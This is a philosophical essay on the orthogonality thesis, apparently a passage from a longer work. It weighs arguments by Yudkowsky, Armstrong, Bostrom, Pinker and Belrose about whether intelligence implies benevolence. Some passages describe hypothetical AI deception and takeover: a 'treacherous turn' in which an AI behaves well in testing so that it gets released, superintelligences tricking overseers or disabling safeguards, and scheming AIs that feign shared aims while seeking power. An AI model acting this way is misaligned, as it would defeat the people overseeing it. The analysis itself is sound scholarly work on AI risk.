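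He says a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. The story involved a mindless physical effect that tightly constrained which outcomes could happen. Comparing this with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that confines the future to a narrow range of possibilities. An AI of this kind would have a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer toward different outcomes.

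Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stores with no use.

The insight that changed his mind was much stronger than weak orthogonality. It covers any utility function, as Bostrom's thesis nearly does, and it suggests that changing the utility function takes no extra ingenuity, which is close to strong orthogonality. This history is therefore good evidence that a claim called "orthogonality" changed an influential person's mind, but weaker evidence that weak orthogonality alone would have done so.

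Yudkowsky diagnoses the original mistake differently. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he says he had equated a "universally compelling argument" with what is right, without noticing or justifying it. This assumes both that some argument would move every sufficiently intelligent mind and that it would move them all towards the right thing. Weak orthogonality conflicts with the first assumption, provided that the right thing is benevolent. The second could fail even if the first were true. If every superintelligence ended up caring only about its own survival, the case for survival would compel all of them, but survival still wouldn't be what people mean by "right".

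### Does this history answer the charge of triviality?

Belrose calls the possibility claim trivial. Defenders can reply that it isn't trivial in the sense of being accepted by everyone, because a capable person once planned to build a superintelligence based on something close to its denial.

Critics can respond that the early argument fails for other reasons. Life may have no objective meaning, or a superintelligence may be unable to find it. But objecting that life probably has no meaning doesn't defeat the argument, because under step 2 we should ignore that possibility. A better response is to reject step 1, because outcomes can matter to us simply because we care about them, whether or not life has a meaning that a machine could discover. Critics who reject step 1 don't need orthogonality to escape the argument, but they would still need it, or something like it, to answer an enthusiast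 who claims, without appealing to meaning, that a smarter machine will be kinder.

Orthogonality can also be used to argue for building AI. If an AI can have nearly any goal, developers can give it a good one, and the thesis doesn't imply that this would be difficult. The thesis also doesn't count against deliberately training an AI to reason about ethics and act on its conclusions. It conflicts only with the expectation that good goals will arise automatically. Yudkowsky's reference page accepts that people could build a nice AI, so this argument is not an objection to the thesis as he now presents it. But it does mean that giving up the early argument doesn't settle whether to build AI.

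Another objection is that weak orthogonality was useful for correcting Yudkowsky in the 1990s but is of no use now. Caplan's (2016) reply to Yudkowsky supports this objection. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", so he did not hold the presumption that the premise corrects. He found the other statements of the thesis too full of jargon to judge.

But the presumption has not disappeared. An August 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*. The title covers only conscious agents with enough knowledge, which may exclude some intelligent machines, but the inference is similar to the one Yudkowsky drew as a teenager. A few such cases refute the claim that nobody thinks this way, though they don't show that the view is common among people who build or regulate AI.

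### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell may be a better-known example. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), she and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued in Toronto on 22 June 2023 against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended. One listener later recalled, without being certain, that Mitchell had said a sufficiently intelligent AI "would know what we want".

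An AI could know what people want without caring about it, just as a con artist often understands a victim's wishes. If Mitchell meant that the AI would do what people want because it understood them, she was relying on something like the presumption of benevolence, and weak orthogonality is a relevant reply. If she meant only that the AI would understand them, her claim was about its abilities, and weak orthogonality doesn't contradict it.

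*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes an earlier podcast debate in which Mitchell gave a fuller version of her view. She argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. If a machine burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task, she said, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that powerful systems could plausibly pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good".

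This is partly a disagreement about the word "intelligent". Russell used it to mean the ability to influence the future in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell included something closer to helpfulness. As with the paperclip maximizer, we might not call the machine intelligent in her sense, but it would be just as dangerous.

Mitchell also has a point that doesn't depend on the definition. In some stories about AI risk, a machine tries to follow an instruction and takes it absurdly literally. Mitchell's opinion piece in The New York Times, *We Shouldn’t be Scared by ‘Superintelligent A.I.’* (2019), calls such catastrophic misreadings a science-fiction trope and argues that discussions of superhuman AI rest on flawed intuitions about intelligence. Understanding its users better will make a machine behave better, but only if it already aims to do what they mean. A commenter on *Stuart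 Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* compares the AI to a person who discovers that their parents wanted them to want something else, and sticks with their own desires.

Interviews recorded just before the 2023 debate suggest that neither opponent of the motion was relying on the presumption. In The Hub (2023), Mitchell says that current systems have no desires. That is a reason to doubt that they have final goals at all, and weak orthogonality doesn't answer it, because it only concerns what goals an agent could have. LeCun doesn't infer good motives from intelligence either. He expects engineers to build machines that are subservient and have no wish to dominate, and he compares this to making turbojets safe, which takes a great deal of work. He may be too optimistic about the engineers.

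### Pinker's argument against fears of domination

LeCun also rejects the idea that an intelligent system will necessarily want to dominate, and the psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same case at greater length. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". Bostrom separates intelligence from goals in almost the same way, but Pinker uses the separation to argue that fears of AI are misplaced. He thinks people who expect a superintelligent robot to overthrow its masters are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence in general.

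Pinker repeats the argument in the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He says that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed system could "just as easily" resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

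Pinker and Bostrom emphasize different parts of the same range of possible minds. Pinker claims that a highly intelligent agent could have harmless goals. Bostrom's thesis entails both this claim and weak orthogonality, but neither of those two entails the other. Anyone who accepts the general separation of intelligence from goals therefore can't infer either kindness or a lust for power from intelligence.

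The possibility of a shmoo shows only that domination isn't inevitable. "Just as easily" sounds like a claim about probability, which that possibility doesn't support, just as the possibility of a paperclip maximizer doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Pinker's remarks about evolution give a stronger argument. If natural selection, rather than a general connection between the two, explains why intelligence and ambition go together in humans, then humans are poor evidence about machines that people design. The same reasoning counts against expecting machines to be kind because thoughtful people often are. Human kindness also has an evolutionary history that machines don't share, although a machine trained on human writing may pick up some of what that history produced.

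Pinker's argument also leaves out a route to danger that doesn't require a desire for power. Yudkowsky told Caplan that an AI doesn't need to hate people to hurt them, because a paperclip maximizer could use their atoms. Bengio says in his interview with The Hub that survival is useful for almost any goal, and that an agent that needs to survive may try to control its surroundings, including people. So when Pinker asks why an AI would want to disable its safeguards, one answer is that they are in the way of something else it wants. This answer needs its own support, which the separation of intelligence from goals doesn't provide.

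Later in the Popular Science article, Pinker argues that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would not flood a town just because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He says that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim unless the machine already cares about the town or about what the speaker intended. A machine whose only goal concerns the water level has no conflicting goals to balance. Pinker does expect engineers to design AI to satisfy many conditions and to test it as they go, which would resolve the tension, but then his confidence rests on the engineers, as LeCun's does.

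Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine will want to dominate people, then raises it to 60% on hearing that the machine is brilliant, because they associate brilliance with ambition. If Pinker's argument completely removes that association, they should return to 10%. Similarly, someone who gives up the presumption of benevolence should return to their earlier confidence that the machine is kind. Neither has learned anything about what the builders wanted or whether their methods worked.

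## Armstrong's possibility proof and the burden of argument

Yudkowsky's early plan needed a machine that would do what is right because it was intelligent. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against taking this for granted in *General purpose intelligence* (2013). In a note at the top of the draft he posted online in 2012, he described his target as the instinctive reply that a smart AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who hold this view to give positive arguments for it instead of assuming it as the default.

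This is the clearest statement of the defeater role. Armstrong could succeed by this standard even if every future machine turned out kind, because he objects to what people are entitled to assume.

Armstrong was writing mainly for philosophers. In an earlier post, *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, he had asked readers for arguments that might persuade "a conservative philosopher who's caught a bad case of moral realism", the view that there are objective moral facts. In the published paper, he concedes that the thesis may seem too obvious to need defending, especially to people who reject moral realism. But he finds that people argue surprisingly often that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He cites Kornai, who draws on Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and Waser, who thinks AIs that start with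 certain mild constraints will drift towards particular moralities.

These are odd examples of an unargued default, since both writers had arguments. Myers and Everett describe something closer to one in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, where they mention an "unspoken assumption" that better performance brings better morals. Because the assumption is unspoken, it remains unclear how many people hold it.

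### From AIXI to agents that could exist

Armstrong defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. These conditions exclude much the same goals as Bostrom's "more or less". "Can exist" might mean that such an agent is possible in theory, or that people could build one if they could build AI at all. Armstrong claims only to make the thesis more likely for agents people could build, not to prove it.

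The theoretical case begins with AIXI, an idealised agent described by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. In the 2012 draft, Armstrong wrote that AIXI and its computable variants work with whatever utility function they are given, so in the extreme theoretical case the thesis "seems trivially true".

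A commenter objected that AIXI can only maximize a reward it receives through its senses, and Armstrong thanked them for the correction. In the published version, he pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal and writes only that the thesis "seems true" in this case. He now uses "trivially true" only for an AI with a separate utility function that its programmers could replace.

The correction matters for Bostrom's thesis, because an agent rewarded for making paperclips may end up caring about the reward and not the paperclips. It makes no difference to weak orthogonality, because an agent that cares only about its reward signal is already non-benevolent.

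Armstrong then turns to agents that could exist in our world. He imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G, and gives it the task of designing a physically possible AI that pursues G. The super-agent would produce the best such AI our world allows, and Armstrong takes this AI to be the highly intelligent agent he was looking for.

But the best AI our world allows might not be very capable. If some physical limit prevented any agent with the goal of making paperclips from becoming intelligent, the super-agent would run into the same limit. Christiano (2015) made a similar point about Yudkowsky's version of the thesis. He thought the only robust argument was about agents with unlimited computing power, which leaves open how efficiently an agent with limited computing power could pursue a given goal. He found 99% confidence in the thesis much too high.

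Armstrong fills this gap by listing what someone who denies the thesis must accept. They must accept that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. A society that badly wanted to design such an algorithm would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and the same society could not achieve G by its own efforts either. The same goes for any alien society. No reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, though he notes that the others all follow from the first.

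One commenter on the draft thought that the length of the list added nothing. G might be inconsistent in some way that nobody has noticed, like a few of the goals Armstrong excludes. All the failures would then follow automatically, and listing them would not make the inconsistency less likely. This is a fair reply if G is one strange goal. But anyone who denies weak orthogonality has to claim that every non-benevolent goal fails in this way, and human history already refutes that claim at the human level. Societies have organised wars of conquest very competently, and Armstrong's examples of scientists who did evil things include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme and experimented on prisoners.

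A dangerous agent also doesn't have to be perfectly efficient. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, each with a productivity that varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still comes out ahead about 48% of the time. He has in mind a project that promotes human values, but the arithmetic is the same for a paperclip maximizer. He also warns that people easily mistake an approach that is 0.0001% as effective as another for one that is 10% as effective. A handicap that large would matter a great deal.

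### Human-level and superhuman systems

For human-level AI, Armstrong starts with the range of goals people already have. A digital copy of a person's brain would share that person's goals, so a human-level AI could have any goal that some human has ever had. Designers could push these goals further by rewarding extreme behaviour.

They could also combine two components. The first checks whether some measurable goal is being achieved, and punishes or erases the second if it isn't. The second has human-level abilities and survival as its overriding goal, so it works to achieve whatever goal the first measures. Armstrong concludes that we could almost certainly give a human-level AI any goal that humans can understand.

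Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that produces a superintelligence might not be able to reach every goal. He considers two views that oppose the thesis. "Incompleteness" is the view that no superintelligence we design could have certain large categories of goals. "Convergence" is the view that all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means narrower than the present range of human motivations.

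Either view would refute Armstrong's thesis, but weak orthogonality would fail only if every remaining goal were benevolent.

Armstrong's main argument against convergence is that designers would resist it. If they had immoral goals and suspected that their machine would drift towards morality, they would use every trick they knew to prevent it. He also imagines an oracle, which is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and pick the best one for G. The two together would be a superintelligent system with goal G. According to Armstrong, someone who still denies the thesis must accept all of the following:

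- Some agents could build a superintelligence but could never build one that shares their own goal.
- That goal could not arise by accident either.
- Nobody could build an oracle, or a general planner whose abilities others could redirect.
- A superintelligence could always trick its overseers, however careful they were.
- We could create an algorithm that does certain things if it will keep running afterwards, but not one that does the same things if we will then switch it off.
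- Every AI would come to care about the real world for its own sake, and not only about a game or a reward channel.
- No trick for controlling a superintelligence would ever work.

Some of these are easier to accept than Armstrong suggests. People who worry about AI often think that a vastly superhuman machine could trick any human overseer, and Armstrong admits that his argument from oversight fails for machines that are "fantastically superhuman". The oracle argument is harder to reject, because it requires only a machine that answers questions accurately and someone with bad goals to ask them.

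### Necessary and likely convergence

Even if all these arguments work, they refute only the view that superintelligences must converge on one set of goals. Someone who thinks that nine in ten superintelligences would turn out benevolent can still reject every item on the list. They can accept that oracles are possible, that overseers sometimes succeed, and that a determined villain could build a malevolent machine, while expecting this to happen rarely.

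Readers of the draft raised this problem at once. One predicted that a typical AI researcher would grant that arbitrary goals are possible and add that "my approach will probably lead to a benevolent AI". Another compared the space of possible minds to the space of possible arrangements of a person's molecules, which does little to help predict what that person's children will be like. A third suggested that intelligent agents with bad goals might be possible but unstable, so that any small drift would carry them to the right goal and unfriendly AI would arise only if somebody deliberately built it. Armstrong answered that the paper was a first step, and that he could deal with such arguments once he had strong foundations.

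Elsewhere in the comments, Armstrong made a stronger claim. One reader suggested that an agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some level of intelligence, and that the same ability might lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this is "very unlikely, not that it's impossible". The reader answered that they had thought such convergence more likely than that before reading the paper, and that the paper had hardly changed their mind.

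The paper does contain one short argument about likelihood. Armstrong asks why, if designers fail to give a machine the goals they want, we should expect its goals to fall within a narrow set. Accidents and faulty code could just as well produce a wider range. This is a reasonable challenge, but it doesn't answer someone who expects the designers to succeed.

However, the exchange met the standard in Armstrong's note, because the reader had given a positive argument instead of relying on a default. Armstrong reconstructed the argument roughly as the claim that some ways of making decisions are objectively worse than others, so there may be an objectively best one. He thought the argument very weak, but conceded that it provided "some small evidence".

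### Can a possible exception undercut a fallible presumption?

In his 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, Geraschenko agreed that arguments from possibility could unsettle someone who thought a particular outcome inevitable, but pointed out that a person can reject orthogonality without thinking any outcome inevitable. Whether weak orthogonality defeats the presumption of benevolence therefore depends on how strong that presumption is.

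Weak orthogonality rebuts the view that intelligence guarantees benevolence. It also undercuts the inference from a machine's high intelligence to its benevolence, if that inference rests only on this view.

If they think intelligence only makes benevolence likely, a possible exception gives them no reason to change their minds. Suppose a patient tests positive for an infection and knows that the test is right 95% of the time. A friend who points out that tests can be wrong gives the patient no reason to become less confident, because the patient already knew that. The patient should stop relying on the test if the friend reports that this laboratory's machine gives a positive result even for tap water.

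What matters is how often each kind of machine would be highly intelligent. Suppose someone thinks a machine is 40% likely to be benevolent, and that 60% of benevolent machines are highly intelligent but only 5% of the others are. Learning that the machine is highly intelligent should raise their confidence to

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

Weak orthogonality is true here, because some highly intelligent machines are not benevolent, but intelligence is still excellent evidence of benevolence. To undercut the inference, someone would have to show that the two percentages are roughly equal:

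Pr(intelligent | benevolent) ≈ Pr(intelligent | not benevolent)

If both were 60%, confidence would stay at 40%. Weak orthogonality requires only that the figure for non-benevolent machines be above zero.

Many people probably hold a mixture of the two presumptions. Someone might give an 80% chance that intelligence guarantees benevolence, and think that if it doesn't, the machine still has a 75% chance of being benevolent. Their total confidence in benevolence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 95%. Weak orthogonality rules out the guarantee and leaves them at 75%. Another person could start at 95% without believing in a guarantee, and would stay at 95%. Weak orthogonality therefore affects people's confidence only to the extent that they had not already allowed for the possibility of an intelligent machine that isn't benevolent.

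Some defenders of the presumption clearly have allowed for it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues, in a passage quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, that people who accept the "practical version" of the thesis can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) rejects the view that superintelligent machines must have good goals, but it also discusses looser evidence, including Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Because Aaronson's argument allows for exceptions like Heisenberg, it is also compatible with the possibility of a paperclip maximizer.

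### Does Armstrong give a reason to distrust intelligence as an indicator?

Armstrong opens the published paper with his own survey of scientists. He describes Darwin as humanitarian and Newton as vindictive, and he lists Philipp Lenard, a Nobel prizewinner who became a Nazi, among those who did real evil. This is the right kind of evidence, because it is about how intelligence and morality are related in practice. But Armstrong picked the examples by hand, just as Aaronson picked a setting that suits the opposite conclusion. Neither compares scientists with everyone else, and we would need that comparison to tell how well intelligence indicates morality, even among humans.

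Armstrong's discussion of machines with a separate utility function gives a better reason. As Yudkowsky had realised, the same planner would work with any utility function, so we couldn't infer such a machine's goals from how well it plans. Intelligence would therefore be a poor indicator of its goals, and if the machines people build worked this way, that would undercut the looser presumption too.

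Armstrong points out, however, that neural networks are not built this way. The same training shapes both their abilities and their goals. That training might connect the two, for better or worse, so a defender of the presumption could reply that the argument doesn't apply to the AI systems people make.

Armstrong's remarks about designers are also relevant. If machines get their goals from the people who make them, or from those people's mistakes, then intelligence has no special power to make machines moral. Anyone who still expected intelligent machines to be benevolent would be trusting their makers, and would need some evidence about them.

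A footnote in Armstrong's paper gives a more specific reason. Intelligent agents often benefit from cooperating, but an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating if cooperation "no longer served its purpose". Much of the decency we see in intelligent people might have the same basis, since most people need other people's help. If so, their decency is poor evidence about a machine that doesn't need anybody's help.

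Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, had already developed this approach more systematically. They consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to good behaviour: an agent might find it useful to behave well, it might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is insufficient, or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately design for it. These arguments target the reasons for the looser presumption that intelligence is a sign of benevolence. If sound, they undercut that presumption in a way that the possibility of a paperclip maximizer does not.

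Armstrong therefore supplies part of what he needs, mostly in his supporting remarks rather than in the proof. He uses the AIXI argument and the lists of what a denier must accept against the guarantee. His case against the looser presumption depends on claims about how designers build machines and why people behave well, and each of those claims could be false even though weak orthogonality is true.

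### Who has to argue for what

Armstrong could still be right about the burden of argument. Someone who tells the public that a machine will be safe because it is intelligent should give them a reason, even if nobody has shown the claim to be false. We can ask for that reason without an orthogonality thesis, but the thesis makes the request harder to dismiss, because the optimist can no longer reply that an intelligent machine with bad goals is inconceivable.

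Some optimists do give a reason. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests AI models on decisions that machines face in science fiction. It interprets the results as evidence that AI acquires common sense as it approaches general intelligence, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely, and presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. The results don't count against weak orthogonality, but they are the sort of evidence Armstrong was asking for. A critic would have to dispute that evidence on its merits, perhaps by asking whether a model's answers about fictional cases reveal its goals.

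The same burden falls on people who predict disaster. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can't assume without argument that a superintelligent agent would have only a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions. It cites evidence that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and are less prone to exploit badly specified goals as a result. A machine could understand morality and not care about it, but anyone who expects that outcome has to argue for it too.

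*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, makes a similar demand from a much less optimistic position. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but denies that we should expect one by default. It argues that competition would favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake over agents that have to keep translating an old idea of "paperclip" into each new understanding of physics. On this view, we shouldn't expect the winners to be kind to humans, so the argument wouldn't restore the presumption of benevolence even if it succeeded.

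Armstrong's draft shows how easily someone could go from doubting that AI will be safe to expecting it to be dangerous. One section proposed a "Bayesian" orthogonality thesis, which said that we must for now treat almost any goal as possible, because nobody yet knows how people will build AI. A commenter objected that Bayesians deal in probabilities, and that giving every possible goal an equal probability would be "clearly wrong". If we did give them equal probabilities, we would conclude that disaster was nearly certain just because we didn't know which goal an AI would have.

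Armstrong did not draw that conclusion. He expected the Bayesian thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, when people would know enough to predict that the AIs would have either the goals their designers wanted or particular kinds of error. He left the section out of the published version, where he says the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they will have to work carefully to instil them.

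Losing a presumption of safety is like learning that someone forged a bridge's inspection certificate. Drivers should no longer assume the bridge is sound, but they have no new evidence of a crack. Closing it may still be wise, because a collapse would kill people and nobody can now rule one out. That decision depends on the stakes and on how often uninspected bridges fall, and people can't learn either from the forgery.

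In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney uses orthogonality in this limited way. He adds the claims that agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, and that it is hard to be sure before deployment that training has removed this tendency. Even then, he concludes only that we shouldn't be "extremely confident" that a new agent won't seek power. He also thinks it is unclear whether removing the tendency will be hard. If it is easy, this argument for danger fails even though orthogonality is true.

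## Bostrom's passage on the default outcome

Armstrong used orthogonality to take away a reason for confidence, and left open how likely bad goals are. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, goes further. In chapter 8, he combines the thesis with several other premises and concludes that the arrival of superintelligence could easily lead to human extinction. Belrose and Greenblatt disagree about how to read the argument, which runs as follows:

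1. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it control what happens afterwards. Its goals would then shape the future.
2. Because of the orthogonality thesis, we cannot "blithely assume" that it will share the values we associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or scientific curiosity.
3. People might manage to build a superintelligence with humane values, but one that values only calculating the digits of pi is "no less possible".
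4. The pi machine is also "technically a lot easier" to build.
5. So unless somebody makes a special effort, the first superintelligence may have a goal of that sort.
6. By instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to want the same means, this machine would probably try to acquire resources and remove threats, and people are both a source of atoms and a possible threat.
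7. Humanity could therefore easily become extinct soon afterwards.

Bostrom admits that the argument has loose ends. A project might be able to stop its machine from gaining a decisive advantage, or might succeed in giving it good goals. He writes in the preface that he placed the book's qualifiers "carefully and deliberately", so it seems fair to hold him to them. He introduces the argument as a case for fearing that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome". He then says that the first superintelligence "may" have a goal like calculating pi, and two paragraphs later that it "could easily" have goals unlike ours. He opens the next chapter by asking what to do if catastrophe is "the default outcome". The claim gets stronger across these passages, although he only supposes the last version.

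### Which reading does the text support?

Belrose thinks the most straightforward reading of chapters 7 and 8 is that Bostrom concludes a bad goal is probable because it is possible. Greenblatt thinks Bostrom is making two separate points. The first is that, given orthogonality, people are wrong to assume that things would necessarily be fine. The second is that simple goals are easier to build in (the ease premise), which suggests that goals like calculating pi are more likely.

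Bostrom's wording mostly supports Greenblatt's reading. Bostrom writes "This suggests" immediately after claiming that the pi machine is easier to build, and he restricts his conclusion to what happens "absent a special effort". The restriction makes sense if he thinks people will build the easier machine unless they try to build the harder one. It would be pointless if he were relying on possibility alone, because effort doesn't change which machines are possible.

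Chapter 7 also counts against Belrose's reading. Bostrom says there that we may be able to predict a superintelligence's behaviour from the goal its designers want it to have, provided they are competent enough to build that goal in. He adds that a machine copied from a person's brain might inherit that person's motives. Someone who thought every possible goal was equally likely would have no reason to expect either of these things.

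But Belrose's reading has some basis. Bostrom had defined the thesis in 2012 in terms of which agents are possible, yet he opens chapter 7 by describing intelligence and final goals as "independent variables". A reader who knows some statistics could easily take this as a claim of statistical independence. Bostrom also says that the first superintelligence may have a "random or reductionistic" goal. The ease premise explains why the goal might be reductionistic, or crudely simple, but not why it might be random. Greenblatt seems about right in thinking that Bostrom tried to avoid the fallacy but should have warned readers about it explicitly, and that he deserves part of the blame for likely misinterpretations.

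### What each premise contributes

Without the ease premise, we are left with only the claim that a pi machine and a humane machine are both possible. The first superintelligence still "may" want only to calculate pi, but only in the sense that nothing rules this out. We no longer have any support for the claim that it "could easily" have such a goal.

The ease premise affects which AI we should expect a hurried team to build. Suppose the team needs a week to give its AI the goal of calculating pi, but ten years to give it humane values. We should expect the team to build the AI that calculates pi. If the two times were swapped, we should expect the humane AI. Both AIs are possible in either case, so the difference in what we expect comes entirely from how easy they are to build.

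Deleting weak orthogonality is more complicated, because the ease premise already implies it. A machine can't be easy to build unless it is possible. To test the weak premise separately, we have to reword the ease premise as a conditional: *if* a superintelligence that wants only to calculate pi is possible, then it is easier to build than a humane one. Bostrom needs weak orthogonality to answer someone who accepts this conditional but argues that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would see that calculating pi is pointless and find something better to do.

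So the argument needs weak orthogonality, because the ease premise would otherwise have nothing to apply to, though weak orthogonality doesn't by itself make catastrophe more likely. The argument doesn't need Bostrom's full thesis, since a single bad goal is enough if it is the one that hurried programmers would choose.

A few pages later, Bostrom uses the weak premise in much the same way, to argue that an AI can know what people want without wanting it itself. His example is a superintelligence with the goal "Make us happy" that implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains, even though it may well understand that nobody meant this.

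The ease premise has a limited scope too, since it only concerns what happens without a special effort. Let e be the probability that the developers make such an effort. The overall probability of a bad goal is then

Pr(bad) = (1 − e) × Pr(bad | no effort) + e × Pr(bad | effort)

Suppose e is 90%, and a bad goal is 90% likely without an effort but only 5% likely with one. The total probability of a bad goal is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%. If efforts fail half the time instead, it rises to 54%. In this example, nearly all the disagreement would be about how often serious efforts fail, and the ease of building a pi machine has little bearing on that.

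Bostrom recognizes this gap. He concedes that it might seem incredible for a project to release an AI without strong grounds for trusting it, then describes one way it could happen. In his scenario, self-driving vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people conclude from years of data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a new, more general AI in a closed environment and release it because it behaves well there.

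This is the looser form of the presumption of benevolence, supported by evidence, and the mere possibility of a pi machine would do little to weaken it. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI, if it were clever enough, would also behave well while it was weak, so that people would let it out. He calls the later change in its behaviour the "treacherous turn". If he is right, friendly and unfriendly machines would both behave well in testing, so researchers couldn't infer good goals from good test results. But his reply depends on claims about how a strategic agent would behave, and these don't follow from orthogonality.

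### Are simple goals easier to build in?

In 2012, Bostrom only asserted that simple goals would be easier, but in the book he gives a reason. It is much easier to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored than one that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice, which is very hard. Bostrom infers that a simple goal is easier for people to code and for an AI to learn, so a programmer who mainly wants to get the AI working as quickly as possible would choose one. This is the right sort of argument for a claim about probability, because it concerns who will choose the goal and why.

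However, it assumes that a programmer writes down a goal and installs it. Developers of today's leading language models instead train a neural network to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They never have to write a program that measures human flourishing, and the network has no obvious place where they could insert a goal like counting the digits of pi.

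In a comment defending her optimism about alignment, Belrose describes the training data as "dripping with human values and concepts". Human writing contains many examples of people caring about one another and very few of anyone caring only about pi. If she is right about the data, and right that goals are hard to instill when data for them is scarce, Bostrom's ordering may even be backwards.

Part of the premise still holds, because developers find it easier to reward something that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, than to reward an improvement in human flourishing. A company in a hurry has a reason to use these easily computed rewards. But a system rewarded for right answers need not end up with right answers as its final goal, so we can't infer what goal the system will have from which rewards are easy to write.

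Greenblatt also rejects the ease premise, even though he defends Bostrom against the charge of fallacy. He hadn't looked up Bostrom's arguments for it, but he expected them to be weak, "at least ex-post". That qualification is fair, because in 2014 nobody had yet made a general-purpose assistant by training a network on human writing, and it was reasonable to imagine a programmer typing in the goal.

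Although the ease premise fails, humane goals may still be hard to instil. A pi machine and a humane machine could both be very hard to make with current methods, and developers might end up with something else that nobody wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue along these lines. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their book, describes their central thesis as being that AIs trained by methods resembling today's will have preferences very different from human ones. That claim could replace the ease premise in Bostrom's argument, but it is about what training does, and orthogonality doesn't support it.

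### Counting possible goals

Another way to get from possible goals to probable ones is to count them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, sets out a typical version of this argument before criticizing it. A superintelligence's goals will fall somewhere in a vast space of possible goals, only a tiny part of which is compatible with human survival. Unless we have a good reason to think that training strongly favours that part, the goals will probably fall outside it.

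This would explain why Bostrom thought the first superintelligence's goal might be "random". He also opens chapter 7 by describing a vast space of possible minds, in which human minds form "a tiny cluster". But he uses the image to warn readers against expecting machines to resemble people, and doesn't calculate any odds from it.

Weak orthogonality can't support a counting argument, because it guarantees only one non-benevolent goal, and every other goal in the space could still be benevolent. A counting argument needs something close to Bostrom's full thesis to supply a long list of bad goals, and a reason to treat those goals as roughly equally likely.

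The second requirement is harder to meet. There are 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 three-letter strings, and only one is "cat", so a monkey hitting three letters at random has a more than 99.99% chance of typing a wrong string. Suppose a competent typist who tries to type "cat" succeeds 98 times out of 100. The typist's chance of typing a wrong string is only 2%, even though the number of wrong strings is the same, because the typist and the monkey choose keys in different ways.

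The count does show that somebody who isn't aiming at "cat" is very unlikely to type it by luck. But a typist who is aiming at "cat" and slips is much more likely to produce "cst" or "vat" than "qzx", and we can't learn that from the count. Similarly, if developers aim at a humane goal and miss, we can't infer from the number of possible goals whether they will miss narrowly, or whether a narrow miss would be harmless.

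### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a version of the argument that concerns scheming. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share people's aims while it plans to gain power. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had described an argument that schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still do well in training, whereas non-schemers need fairly specific ones. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

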